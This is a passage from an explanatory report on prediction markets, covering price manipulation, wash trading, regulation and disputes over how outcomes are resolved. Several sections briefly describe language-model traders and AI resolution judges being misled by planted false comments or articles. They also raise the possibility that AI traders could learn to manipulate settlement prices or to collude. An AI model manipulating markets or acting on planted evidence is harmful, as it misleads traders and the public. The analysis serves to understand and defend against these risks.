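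Trading costs weaken that protection. At a price of 50 cents, a clue that is right two times in three changes a contract's expected value by about 17 cents, which is well worth trading on. At 98 cents, the same kind of clue adds only about 1 cent if it supports the price and subtracts about 2 cents if it contradicts it. If trading costs more than 2 cents, traders with either clue stay out, and the price doesn't reflect what they know. Relying heavily on the price can also keep traders out, whatever the price is. The AI trader that found a 20-cent error, for example, saw only 2 cents of it as worth correcting.

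A published probability can preserve more information than a choice between two options. If the market price is 60 percent, a bot forecasts 58 percent, and readers know that it gives the price a weight of 0.9, they can calculate that its own research produced an estimate of 40 percent. They can't do this if the bot keeps the weight secret or copies the price exactly. A simpler solution is for the bot to record one forecast before it sees any price and another afterward.

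Leaving the price out of the prompt isn't enough to hide it from a bot that searches the web, because the bot can find the market itself or an article that quotes the odds. Alur and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites for this reason, as did Afifi and colleagues. ForecastBench's Baseline leaderboard withholds the price, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

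## Can AI traders manipulate prices, and are they corrected?

Anyone with money can push a prediction-market price away from the best estimate, and in a thin market a few hundred dollars may be enough. Other traders tend to reverse large, obvious distortions, but small ones can last for months. The known cases involve people, and most claims about what AI might add are still conjecture.

### Manipulation, inside knowledge and control of the event

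Price manipulation means trading to change the published probability. For example, a donor might buy Yes contracts on her candidate to make him look like the favorite, even if she expects to lose the money. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) notes that politicians used to bet on themselves for this reason.

An insider trading for profit usually moves the price toward the truth. A US Army sergeant faces criminal charges over alleged Polymarket bets on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*.

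Other traders can change the outcome they are betting on. George Santos, a former congressman, traded on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines how a trader in short-term bitcoin contracts could try to move the bitcoin price at the moment of settlement.

### Why a manipulator might make prices more accurate

When a manipulator pays too much for a contract, anyone who knows it is overpriced can profit by selling. Hanson and Oprea (2009) formalized this argument in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. In their model, the manipulator wants both a profit and a price close to a target that the other traders don't know.

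The argument needs three things to be true of the other traders:

1. They know that someone may be manipulating the price. If they expect a campaign to buy about 1,000 contracts, they treat purchases of that size as no news, and the expected push has no effect on the price. Only the part they couldn't predict moves it.
2. Some of them know the true chance, or can find it out. Otherwise they can't distinguish a manipulator from a well-informed buyer.
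3. They have enough money to trade against the manipulator, and expect to earn more than their research and fees cost.

The unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading then works like noise trading, which is buying and selling at random. *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson's plain summary of the argument, describes manipulators as noise traders whose losses attract informed traders.

Hanson and Oprea adapted a model by the economist Albert Kyle, and a simple version of Kyle's model shows how the effect works. Let σ be the typical difference between a contract's true value and its opening price, and let *u* be the typical net number of contracts that uninformed traders buy or sell. If *N* traders know the true value:

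expected profit of each informed trader = σ × u/(√N × (N + 1))

typical error left in the price = σ/√(N + 1)

Suppose σ is 20 cents, *u* is 5,000 contracts and research costs $400. One informed trader would earn $500 before that cost, but two would earn only $236 each, so only one does the research and the price is typically wrong by 14 cents. If manipulators double *u* to 10,000, two informed traders would earn $471 each, so a second trader does the research and the typical error falls to 11.5 cents.

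The manipulators improve the price here only because they attract another informed trader. If nobody else could do the research, the error would stay at 14 cents, because the one informed trader would trade more. The model also assumes that informed traders have unlimited money and that market makers know how much uninformed trading to expect. Neither assumption fits a small market on a House race.

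Laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on whether manipulators can mislead people who rely on market prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, some traders had a stake in what outside observers would forecast after seeing the price. These traders tried to move the price, but the observers' forecasts became no less accurate. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded traders whose only aim was manipulation could mislead the people relying on the price.

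The manipulator's share of the money may explain part of the difference. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulated an election market in which a large biased trader needed about 40 percent of all traders' capital to cause a meaningful error, and the error was temporary. That threshold depends on the simulation's settings, but one person could easily reach it in a market where everyone else has staked $500 in total.

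### What it costs to hold a false price

The logarithmic scoring rule makes the cost easy to calculate. If the true chance is *t* and a manipulator moves the price from *t* to *q*, her expected loss is:

b × [t × ln(t/q) + (1 − t) × ln((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

With *b* = 100, raising a price from 0.50 to 0.70 takes 84.73 shares and costs $51.08, as in the earlier example. If the true chance is still 50 percent, those shares are worth $42.36 on average, so the trader loses about $9 on average. A larger distortion costs far more. If the true chance is 4 percent, raising the price from 0.04 to 0.96 would lose the trader about $292 on average.

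These figures assume that nobody trades against the manipulator. If another trader pushes the price back to 0.50, that trader expects to gain the $9 she expects to lose. To restore the false price, she must spend another $51 and expect to lose another $9. If she does this after each of ten corrections, her total expected loss reaches about $96, so repeated correction can stop her by using up her money or making her give up.

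A brief distortion can cost much less. If nobody has traded in response and the market charges no fees, she can sell her shares back to the automatic market maker for the full $51.08, having shown the public a 70 percent probability at no cost. On an order book she would lose the gap between the buying and selling prices, but she would still avoid the risk of holding the contracts until the question resolves. A manipulator who only needs the false probability to appear in one news story can succeed even if other traders correct it afterward.

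### Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment

Economists used to think markets undo manipulation quickly. Rasooly and Rozzi cite a 1998 experiment in which Colin Camerer placed and then canceled large bets at racetracks, and the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prediction markets, except briefly.

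Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 yes-or-no markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

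Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the Yes and No groups must come from the bets or from chance. The gap started at about 10 points and closed slowly:

| Time after the bet | Gap between the Yes and No groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

The 95 percent interval for the 60-day figure is roughly 3 to 8 points, so the effect had not disappeared by then. Traders removed a quarter of the distortion in the first week but only another 6 percent of it over the next three weeks.

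Busier markets recovered faster. The next table compares the gap after one week, with markets above the median on each measure in the second column.

| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous day | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Many traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
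| Many comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| High total volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the same direction, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and it would not be after correcting for five comparisons. The Metaculus result suggests that traders correct a price more readily when they have another forecast to compare it with, though only about 9 percent of the markets had one.

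Traders had little to gain from reversing Rasooly and Rozzi's bets. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's play money to move, worth $2 in charitable donations at the time. Near even odds, a trader who reversed the most expensive of these bets would have gained about ten cents' worth of play money on average, which probably explains why few people did so.

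In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi used a Manifold currency that traders could redeem for dollars. They moved 110 markets by 4 points each, at an average cost of $15.72, and followed them for about a week. The gap between the groups shrank but was still visible on every day they measured. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, though the sample was too small to be sure. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices recovered by about the same amount, 43 percent with the redeemable currency and 51 percent with play money.

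Bots looking for mispriced contracts already did much of the trading on Manifold, and they did not prevent this. A 5-point error is hard to spot because traders can't tell from the price alone whether 45 or 50 percent is right. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that larger shocks would fade sooner because they would look less plausible. They also think their results understate the danger, since they traded only once in each market and a determined manipulator could trade repeatedly.

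### Thin political markets

In August 2026 reports spread that a few hundred dollars could move the odds on political markets. According to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, a CNN presenter had quoted a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House in which traders had bet only $16,000 in total. The order books of similar-sized markets suggested that a few hundred dollars could move such a price by 10 points.

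This estimate is based on waiting orders, not an actual trade. It shows how far the price would move at once, but not how long it would stay there. The price would move much less in a large market. During the 2024 presidential race, buying one million Trump contracts on Polymarket would have raised the price only from 60.7 to about 62 cents, according to the LessWrong post *Isn't this just someone rich, spending money*. That purchase would have cost more than $600,000.

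Most political markets are much closer to the first kind. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on Kalshi and on Polymarket's two exchanges up to August 10. In 87 percent of them, either traders had bet less than $10,000 or very few traders held most of the contracts. On Polymarket's international exchange, the top 1 percent of wallets, or about 400, accounted for 68 percent of the volume. Ten wallets had bet on 426 of the 470 seats.

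Concentrated trading alone doesn't show that a market is manipulated, or even inaccurate. Bossaerts and colleagues found that a small minority of informed traders can make a market forecast well. A wallet active in 426 races may also belong to a market maker. The group, which campaigns against corruption, measured how exposed the markets were to manipulation but did not test whether anyone had moved prices.

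In early 2026, a false price on Polymarket reached the public through news reports. When Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California, a user called Fine-Tributary spent more than $44,000 on contracts that would pay out if he won. The price implied a 96 percent chance of victory, although polls put his support at about 4 percent. Other traders bet against him and the price fell, but by then the New York Post and the California Post had reported a surge of support for him, according to bangkokbiznews.

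Support in a crowded primary isn't a probability of winning, so the true chance may have been well above 4 percent, but 96 percent was plainly wrong. The buyer's motive is unknown. The buyer may have been trying to manipulate the price, sincerely believed in the candidate's chances or placed a careless order. Traders corrected the price, as Hanson and Oprea would expect, but too late for those newspapers' readers.

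The same uncertainty about motive arose in 2024, when a group of new accounts bet about $33 million on Trump and other Republicans. According to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*, Polymarket traced the accounts to a French trader and concluded that he was betting on his own view of the race. Polymarket was investigating one of its best customers, but that explanation is plausible, since he stood to make a large profit if Trump won.

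Candidates' supporters have a motive to manipulate prices because newsrooms now quote the odds. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* quotes Matthew Wein, a former Homeland Security adviser, who warned that thinly traded markets can give people with money "disproportionate narrative power." A wrong price can also do damage without any manipulation. After Spencer Pratt finished third in the June vote for mayor of Los Angeles, some of his supporters cited his earlier market odds as evidence that the election was rigged.

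### Wash trading and false volume

Wash trading raises a market's volume without anyone taking on real risk, which makes it harder for readers to avoid thin markets by trusting only those with high volume.

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for groups of Polymarket wallets that traded mainly with one another and ended up holding nothing. Their method gives every wallet a starting score, the share of its trading that took place in markets where it later closed its position. It then repeatedly replaces each score with:

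new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of the wallets it trades with)

Each trading partner counts in proportion to the number of contracts traded. Two wallets that trade only with each other and always close their positions keep a score of 1. A market maker may also close every position, but many of its customers hold their contracts until the outcome. If the customers' scores average 0.2, the market maker scores ½ × (1 + 0.2), or 0.6. The researchers flag wallets that score above a threshold and count trades between two flagged wallets as wash trades.

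The resulting estimate is that wash trading averaged 25 percent of Polymarket's volume over three years, but the share varied widely. It was nearly 60 percent in December 2024, about 5 percent in May 2025 and about 20 percent in early October 2025. Bloomberg reports that wash trading was much more common in sports markets (45 percent) than in election markets (17 percent).

The wash traders were probably hoping to receive a digital token. Polymarket's founder had hinted that the company might issue one, and crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, so faking activity cost little. Sirolly told Bloomberg that wash trading tended to peak after rumors about the token, while real trading peaked after news about the events.

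Other estimates are lower, partly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sirolly and colleagues | Trades within suspicious groups, all markets | 25% of volume on average |
| *Whether Is Not When* | Same method, selected markets with deadlines | 13.8% of contracts traded |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | Purchases by wallets with very few trading partners | 3.9% of dollars paid |
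| Dubach | Trades with oneself and quickly reversed trades | 0.97% in the median market |

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) covers only markets on whether something will happen by a certain date. Dubach presents his figure as a lower bound, because his test misses any scheme that passes contracts through three or more wallets. In his sample, the share reached 22 percent in the worst market. The test used by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe flagged 17.7 percent of wallets, but it overcounts small accounts, because someone who has made a single purchase from one seller also has very few trading partners.

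The apparent amount of wash trading also depends on whether researchers count contracts or dollars. When they count contracts, a one-cent contract counts as much as a 90-cent one, so a wash trader can generate a million contracts of volume with $10,000. The same activity looks much smaller when they count dollars.

False volume misleads readers about how many people's trades produced a price. If a quarter of the trading is fake, a market that appears to have $12,000 of volume has only $9,000, and an outsider who ignores markets below $10,000 would wrongly include it. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the study, told Bloomberg that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Wash trading probably harms trust in the venues more than their prices, since most of it seems to have been done to get a token rather than to move a price toward a particular probability.

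Wash trading can also set a false price in a thin market. Suppose the best bid is 45 cents and the best offer is 85. A manipulator offers one contract at 70 cents from one wallet and buys it with another. The last traded price becomes 70 cents, and she has spent only the fees because she paid herself. The midpoint between the best bid and best offer is more reliable here because it returns to 65 cents once her order is filled.

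### What AI might change

Running many fake accounts was already easy before language models. Sirolly and colleagues flagged about 176,000 of 1.26 million wallets (14 percent), and simple scripts could have run all of them. A language model could make a group of accounts harder to detect by giving each one its own habits, trade sizes and comments, though this is conjecture. It is also conjecture that the comments themselves could move prices, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest testing this in future experiments.

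Arbitrage programs already correct some false prices. For example, if a manipulator pushes up one candidate's price in a race and leaves the others alone, the programs can exploit the inconsistency between the prices. A single yes-or-no market has no such inconsistency, so someone has to research the question to correct a false price.

Cheap AI research should help traders correct manipulated prices. Suppose a manipulator spends $300 to move a price from 50 to 60 cents. She gets about 545 contracts and overpays by an average of 5 cents each, so a trader who reverses the move can expect to gain about $27. An AI forecast at $8, the price Alexander paid, would be worth buying for that gain if it was accurate enough, but not for a gain of ten cents on Manifold. Nobody has repeated Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment in a market full of current AI traders, so the size of this benefit is conjecture.

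In the nearest laboratory test, Galanis started some markets at 30 or 70 cents instead of 50. On average, the false starting price had no detectable effect on the price the AI traders reached, but it did have an effect at the hardest level, where they struggled to work out the answer. This fits Hanson and Oprea's condition that someone must be informed. The false price was easier to correct than a real attack would be, because the traders' clues together always gave the answer and no one kept pushing the price back.

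A manipulator may not need to trade at all if she can mislead programs that read the web. In the simulated stock market of Ross and colleagues, eight false comments per round were enough to make language models trade the price away from its true value. A real attempt on a prediction market would be harder to recognize. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn 2026) describes a stunt with fake polls that may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. The stunt shows that false evidence about an election can circulate, but not that anyone aimed it at trading bots.

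Some bots appear to copy large trades, so a manipulator's purchase could lead them to buy too and push the price further. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who give the market price more weight in their estimates undo less of the manipulation, and those who take the price as their estimate undo none. Markets with many AI traders that rely heavily on the price could therefore recover slowly. How many real traders rely on the price this heavily is unknown.

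A manipulator could also use a program to watch the market and buy again after every correction. The program would defend the false price faster and with less effort, but each round would still cost her money on average. The dishonest agents in Begin and colleagues' simulations lost money in much the same way. Several AI traders might also support a false price without any agreement between their owners. Galanis cites simulations in which AI speculators learned to collude, but those simulations did not involve prediction markets.

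### How regulators and exchanges police it

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices event contracts mainly through Rule 180.1, which forbids intentional or reckless deception. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule is narrower than the ban on insider trading in stocks. A trader may use private information unless she obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source.

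Exchanges must also avoid listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. The commission issued an advisory on this requirement earlier in 2026, according to the law firm Katten. In June, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) proposed new rules on which contracts the commission may prohibit as contrary to the public interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the manipulation requirement in place. The proposal also does not treat election contracts as prohibited gaming. Exchanges can therefore keep listing thousands of thinly traded election markets unless the commission finds them too easy to manipulate.

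In September the CFTC singled out contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Exchanges must address these contracts' heightened risk of manipulation before listing them, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

The commission settled with former congressman George Santos on July 31, 2026, for trading on an event he controlled. Foley & Lardner (2026) reports that he agreed to pay $35,000, half of it profit and half a penalty, and accepted a three-year trading ban. Kalshi then banned him for life and fined him $71,356 after finding that he had misled the public about his plans to profit from his trades, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. The fine was exactly four times the $17,839 he made, a figure from Neumeister (2026), *‘I bet on myself. Literally’*. Kalshi announced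 a fine and a temporary ban in a North Carolina congressional case on the same day.

Exchange rules can be stricter than the law. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* points out that some exchanges forbid trading on any event the trader can influence, whether or not she uses that influence. Such a rule is easy to apply to a politician betting on his own attendance. It doesn't cover a trader with no connection to the campaign who buys contracts to make a candidate look popular. Her motive would be much harder to prove, because a sincere bettor could place the same orders.

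Automated trading makes intent even harder to prove. If an owner tells a program to push up a price, Rule 180.1 plausibly applies to the owner as to any other trader. But if the owner tells the program only to make money, and it learns that a burst of purchases attracts copycats it can sell to, the commission would have to show that the owner was at least reckless. The Santos case offers little guidance on that question. The commission's Innovation Advisory Committee discussed prediction markets and AI in derivatives markets at its first meeting, on August 20, but as separate topics.

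Detection also depends on who can see the trades. Outsiders can search Polymarket's public records for suspicious patterns, as the Columbia researchers did, but on Kalshi they must rely on the exchange and its regulator to find manipulation.

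## Can AI systems influence how a question is resolved?

AI systems already play a small part in resolving questions. Kalshi uses a language model to check its staff's decisions, and UMA, the project that settles disputes for Polymarket, has tested one that proposes answers. But people caused the best-documented failures by voting on markets they had bet on, editing a map, threatening a reporter and apparently pushing the price of bitcoin just before a payout. An AI system could exploit most of the same weaknesses.

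### Why a false record does more damage than a false price

Traders can profit by correcting a false price. If a manipulator can change the recorded answer instead, they profit by betting with her, because a contract pays according to the record. Let *t* be the true chance of an event, *c* the chance that the oracle records Yes when the event didn't happen, and *m* the chance that it records No when the event did happen. Then:

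fair price = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × c

Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. The oracle always records Yes if it happens, but also has a 20 percent chance of recording Yes if it doesn't. The fair price of a Yes contract that pays $1 is then 28 cents. A trader who knows the true chance and sells at 15 cents loses 13 cents per contract on average. The best-informed traders will therefore bring the price to 28 cents, and a newspaper that treats the price as the chance of the event will report nearly three times the true figure.

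Forecasting platforms have a similar problem. They score bots against the recorded answers, and companies such as Mantic train models on those answers, so a bot can do better by learning to predict the oracle's mistakes.

### How three venues decide an outcome

Polymarket's international exchange leaves most decisions to UMA. Polymarket describes up to four steps:

1. A proposer picks the winning outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses it.
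2. Anyone can dispute the answer within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out.
3. A first dispute leads to a second proposal, which is open to dispute in the same way.
4. A second dispute leads to one or two days of debate, after which holders of UMA's digital token vote for about two days.

Since August 2025, only approved accounts can propose how a Polymarket market resolves by default, although Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone. According to UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025), an account needed to have made at least 20 proposals in three months with more than 95 percent accuracy, and 37 accounts qualified. Their proposals had been 99.7 percent accurate, compared with 85.8 percent for everyone else's.

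Shepstone writes in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that about 98.5 percent of markets never reach a vote. In a vote, people with more tokens have more influence. Voters submit their answers secretly before revealing them, and those who vote against the majority can lose part of their stake. The designers expected voters who can't coordinate to choose the true answer, because each would expect the others to choose it. But the system rewards agreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong.

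Shepstone estimates that half of UMA's tokens would have cost about $22 million in early 2026, when Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. The comparison is rough. Buying that many tokens would raise their price, and only a small part of the $330 million would depend on any one vote. But many holders don't vote, so an attacker might need far fewer than half.

Polymarket's staff can also influence how a market is resolved by issuing clarifications of its rules. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA voters overturning a clarification. According to an audit of UMA's newer software by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026), a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also resolve a market through a separate route. This lets people step in when the usual process fails, but traders then have to trust those people. On Polymarket's US exchange, the company's own markets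 team decides outcomes.

Kalshi also decides outcomes itself. Each contract names a source, such as the National Weather Service for temperatures. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, the wait is typically one hour to more than twelve, depending mainly on when the source publishes. One employee enters the outcome and a second decides it independently. An AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, then compares both answers with its own, according to The Paypers. Harder cases get further review, and a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision. If Kalshi can't determine the outcome, for example because data is missing, it decides on a fair payout. Traders can ask for a review but have no formal right of appeal.

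On Metaculus, staff resolve each question from its named source. Forecasters can object in the comments, and staff can annul a question if its wording or source proves inadequate. They annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 bot tournament. Metaculus can annul questions often because forecasters lose only points when it does, whereas Kalshi and Polymarket have to divide real money between traders.

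### Disputed votes and ambiguous wording

In March 2025, UMA voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the Trump administration, although nobody had confirmed one. Shepstone reports that one holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about 25 percent of the vote. That holder couldn't decide the result alone but needed only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Other voters had a reason to join what looked like the winning side. Polymarket called the episode "unprecedented" but gave no refunds. Polymarket Guide's *Why the Changes Were Made* lists the vote among the controversies that led the company to seek more control over resolution.

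Voters often have a financial interest in the answer. Barron's (2026) took a random sample of 50 markets that had gone to a UMA vote and found voters with active bets on the outcome in 36 of them. In every case, they voted for the side they had bet on. This doesn't prove that the bets influenced the votes, since someone who had honestly studied the question would also bet and vote the same way. Even so, these voters had a conflict of interest that courts don't allow judges to have. According to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), a lawsuit filed by July 2026 alleges that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth is open to manipulation.

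Other disputes have concerned the meaning of a word. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that the operation was not an "invasion", because the rules required an intent to establish control over territory. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June, an interim agreement with Iran led to a dispute over what counted as "permanent" peace in a $345 million market.

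Two venues can also settle the same event differently. When the rapper Cardi B danced on stage during the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show and appeared to mouth the lyrics, Polymarket decided she had performed and paid Yes holders a dollar. Kalshi found the outcome ambiguous and paid its Yes holders the last traded price, 26 cents. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) also describes the split. Two markets with well-informed traders could therefore show different probabilities for what looks like the same question.

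Kalshi has made simpler mistakes too. In January 2026, it wrongly settled several markets on how many games football teams would win, and at first refunded winners only their stakes. It paid them in full after posts about the error drew more than a million views, according to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*.

### The map and the missile report

In November 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15. The outcome depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Under the rules, which Struct reproduces, Yes would win if the map showed any part of a particular intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia later retreated.

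On November 15, the map showed a Russian advance that had not taken place. 404 Media reports that the advance disappeared from the map after the market resolved. Some traders stood to make a profit of up to 33,000 percent, which implies a price of about a third of a cent per contract. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, the institute disavowed the edit and removed the employee responsible, but said little else.

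The market relied on one source, a map from the Institute for the Study of War, and paid out on an unfinished version of it. The institute has since begun marking the map to show when staff are editing it and when the day's changes are final. Waiting for the final version would probably have prevented the false payout.

In March 2026, people who appeared to have bet that Iran would not strike Israel on March 10 tried to get a journalist to change his report. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh that day. They wanted him to write that Israel had intercepted the missile, because an intercepted missile would not count as a strike. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on the question.

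Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what followed. Strangers emailed him to ask for a correction, and someone circulated a forged reply in which he seemed to agree to one. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. A man who claimed he stood to lose $900,000 then threatened Fabian's life and mentioned details about his family. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian didn't change the report and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

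A language model could write large numbers of such emails and forged replies, adapted to each reporter. There is no sign that anyone used one against Fabian.

### Pushing the price of bitcoin before a payout

Traders can also change the event itself. In Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin markets, Up wins if bitcoin's price at the end is at least as high as at the start. Someone who holds Up contracts can therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price up to the starting level or higher. Until August 2026, the result depended on the price at a single moment, as reported by Chainlink, an oracle service that combines prices from many exchanges.

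*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the five-minute markets launched in February 2026, the net amount of buying or selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 percent. The rise was almost four times as large when the two sides were nearly even and a small price change could decide the result. About a quarter of the price movement in these close markets reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a more lasting effect.

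The researchers classified the tenth of markets with the most unusual last-second trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When the last-second trading in those markets went against a side with at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in other markets. The researchers also identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the markets classified as manipulated and nothing overall in the rest.

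The wallet figures are weaker evidence than they seem because the researchers chose the wallets for their profits in the manipulated markets. Lucky traders chosen the same way would also have shown large gains there and none elsewhere. Large last-second trades make upsets more likely whatever the traders' motive. The timing of the trades, their concentration in close markets and the reversals are harder to explain without manipulation.

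Polymarket then changed its rules, which provided a better test. From August 14, 2026, it compared 60-second average prices instead of single prices. A trader who raises bitcoin's price by $60 for the last ten seconds of the minute now raises the average by only $10. The table compares the 79 days before the change began with 79 days under the new rule.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
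| Extra trading in the last ten seconds, compared with 2025 | 30% | 13% |
| Extra concentration in close markets | Large | None detectable |
| Strong favorites that lost after a large trade against them | 27% | 2.5% |
| Strong favorites that lost in other markets | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profits in manipulated markets of 921 wallets chosen for their earlier gains | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The third and fourth rows identify the favorite ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before the end under the new one. If some of the 921 wallets' earlier gains were luck, their earnings would probably have fallen even without the rule change. But luck wouldn't explain why the extra trading in close markets disappeared. The researchers also found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute instead.

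Longer markets also seem to help. Last-second trading rose only about 7 percent in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts, with no reversal afterward. The researchers also suggest choosing the closing moment at random or limiting the size of bets. Kalshi's cryptocurrency contracts take one price per second over the last minute and discard the highest and lowest fifths before averaging. A ten-second push changes ten of the 60 prices, fewer than the 12 that Kalshi's formula discards at each end, so it would have little effect.

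The study doesn't show how the traders placed their orders. The 921 wallets each took part in about 20 markets a day, which a simple program could do without a language model. An AI trader told only to make money might discover the same strategy.

### Language models as judges

UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot reads Polymarket questions, gathers evidence and recommends an answer. When the bot launched, UMA published its recommendations on X alongside the work of human proposers and did not submit them to the oracle. UMA later replaced the bot's single model call with several models that answer questions and others that check the answers.

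Four sources give accuracy figures for this bot and similar systems. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) covers GPT-4o, the Truth Bot and people who answer questions for UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) adds a test by Chainlink. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates the accuracy of a FutureSearch system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them months later. The last row below gives UMA's own figure for its approved proposers.

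| Who answered | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Polymarket, all subjects | 89.3% |
| Chainlink's language model | Sports | 99.7% |
| Chainlink's language model | Politics and cryptocurrency | 84–85% |
| Truth Bot | All subjects | 75% or about 90% |
| Truth Bot | Sports and asset prices | 99.3% |
| FutureSearch's system | 1,499 questions it wrote itself | about 95% |
| People answering for UMA | All subjects | 98.2% |
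| Approved proposers | Polymarket, all subjects | 99.7% |

The sources give different accuracy figures for the Truth Bot. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the lower figure and attributes many of the errors to answers submitted too early. The higher figure may exclude those answers or describe a later version of the bot. The systems also answered different questions, so small differences between their accuracy figures mean little. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

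Even so, a language model that is right 90 percent of the time would give 100 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, while UMA's human answerers would give about 18. The model's errors would also be concentrated in subjects such as politics, where outsiders are more likely to use a market as a check than in sports. Disputes could correct some of these errors, but in a small market the losing traders may have too little at stake to risk a $750 bond.

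Wrong answers also distort the scores of AI forecasters. If 5 percent of recorded answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong, a forecaster that always knows the truth and states it with certainty will have a Brier score of 0.05 instead of zero. On the questions FutureSearch wrote, Bosse and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.134 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.149 for GPT-5. A 5 percent error rate could matter when two models' scores are this close, especially if the model being tested makes some of the same mistakes as the model that records the answers.

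a16z crypto, the blog of a venture capital firm, describes a proposal to record the exact model and prompt on the blockchain when a contract opens. Nobody could then change the judge after placing a bet. But anyone planning an attack would know exactly which model to fool, and could spend weeks testing false articles on it before publishing the one that worked. A false article could mislead an AI judge much as false comments misled the AI traders in the simulated stock market, although no such attack on a prediction market is known. Traders who use the same model would also tend to accept the false report, and the price would agree with the wrong answer.

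Asking more models may not solve the problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites research in which language models were much worse than people at detecting errors, and in which debate between agents sometimes reduced accuracy. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) is more positive, finding that models were poor at predicting which Polymarket questions would be disputed, but reliable and consistent at evaluating the disputes afterward. However, a consistent model can still repeat the same error.

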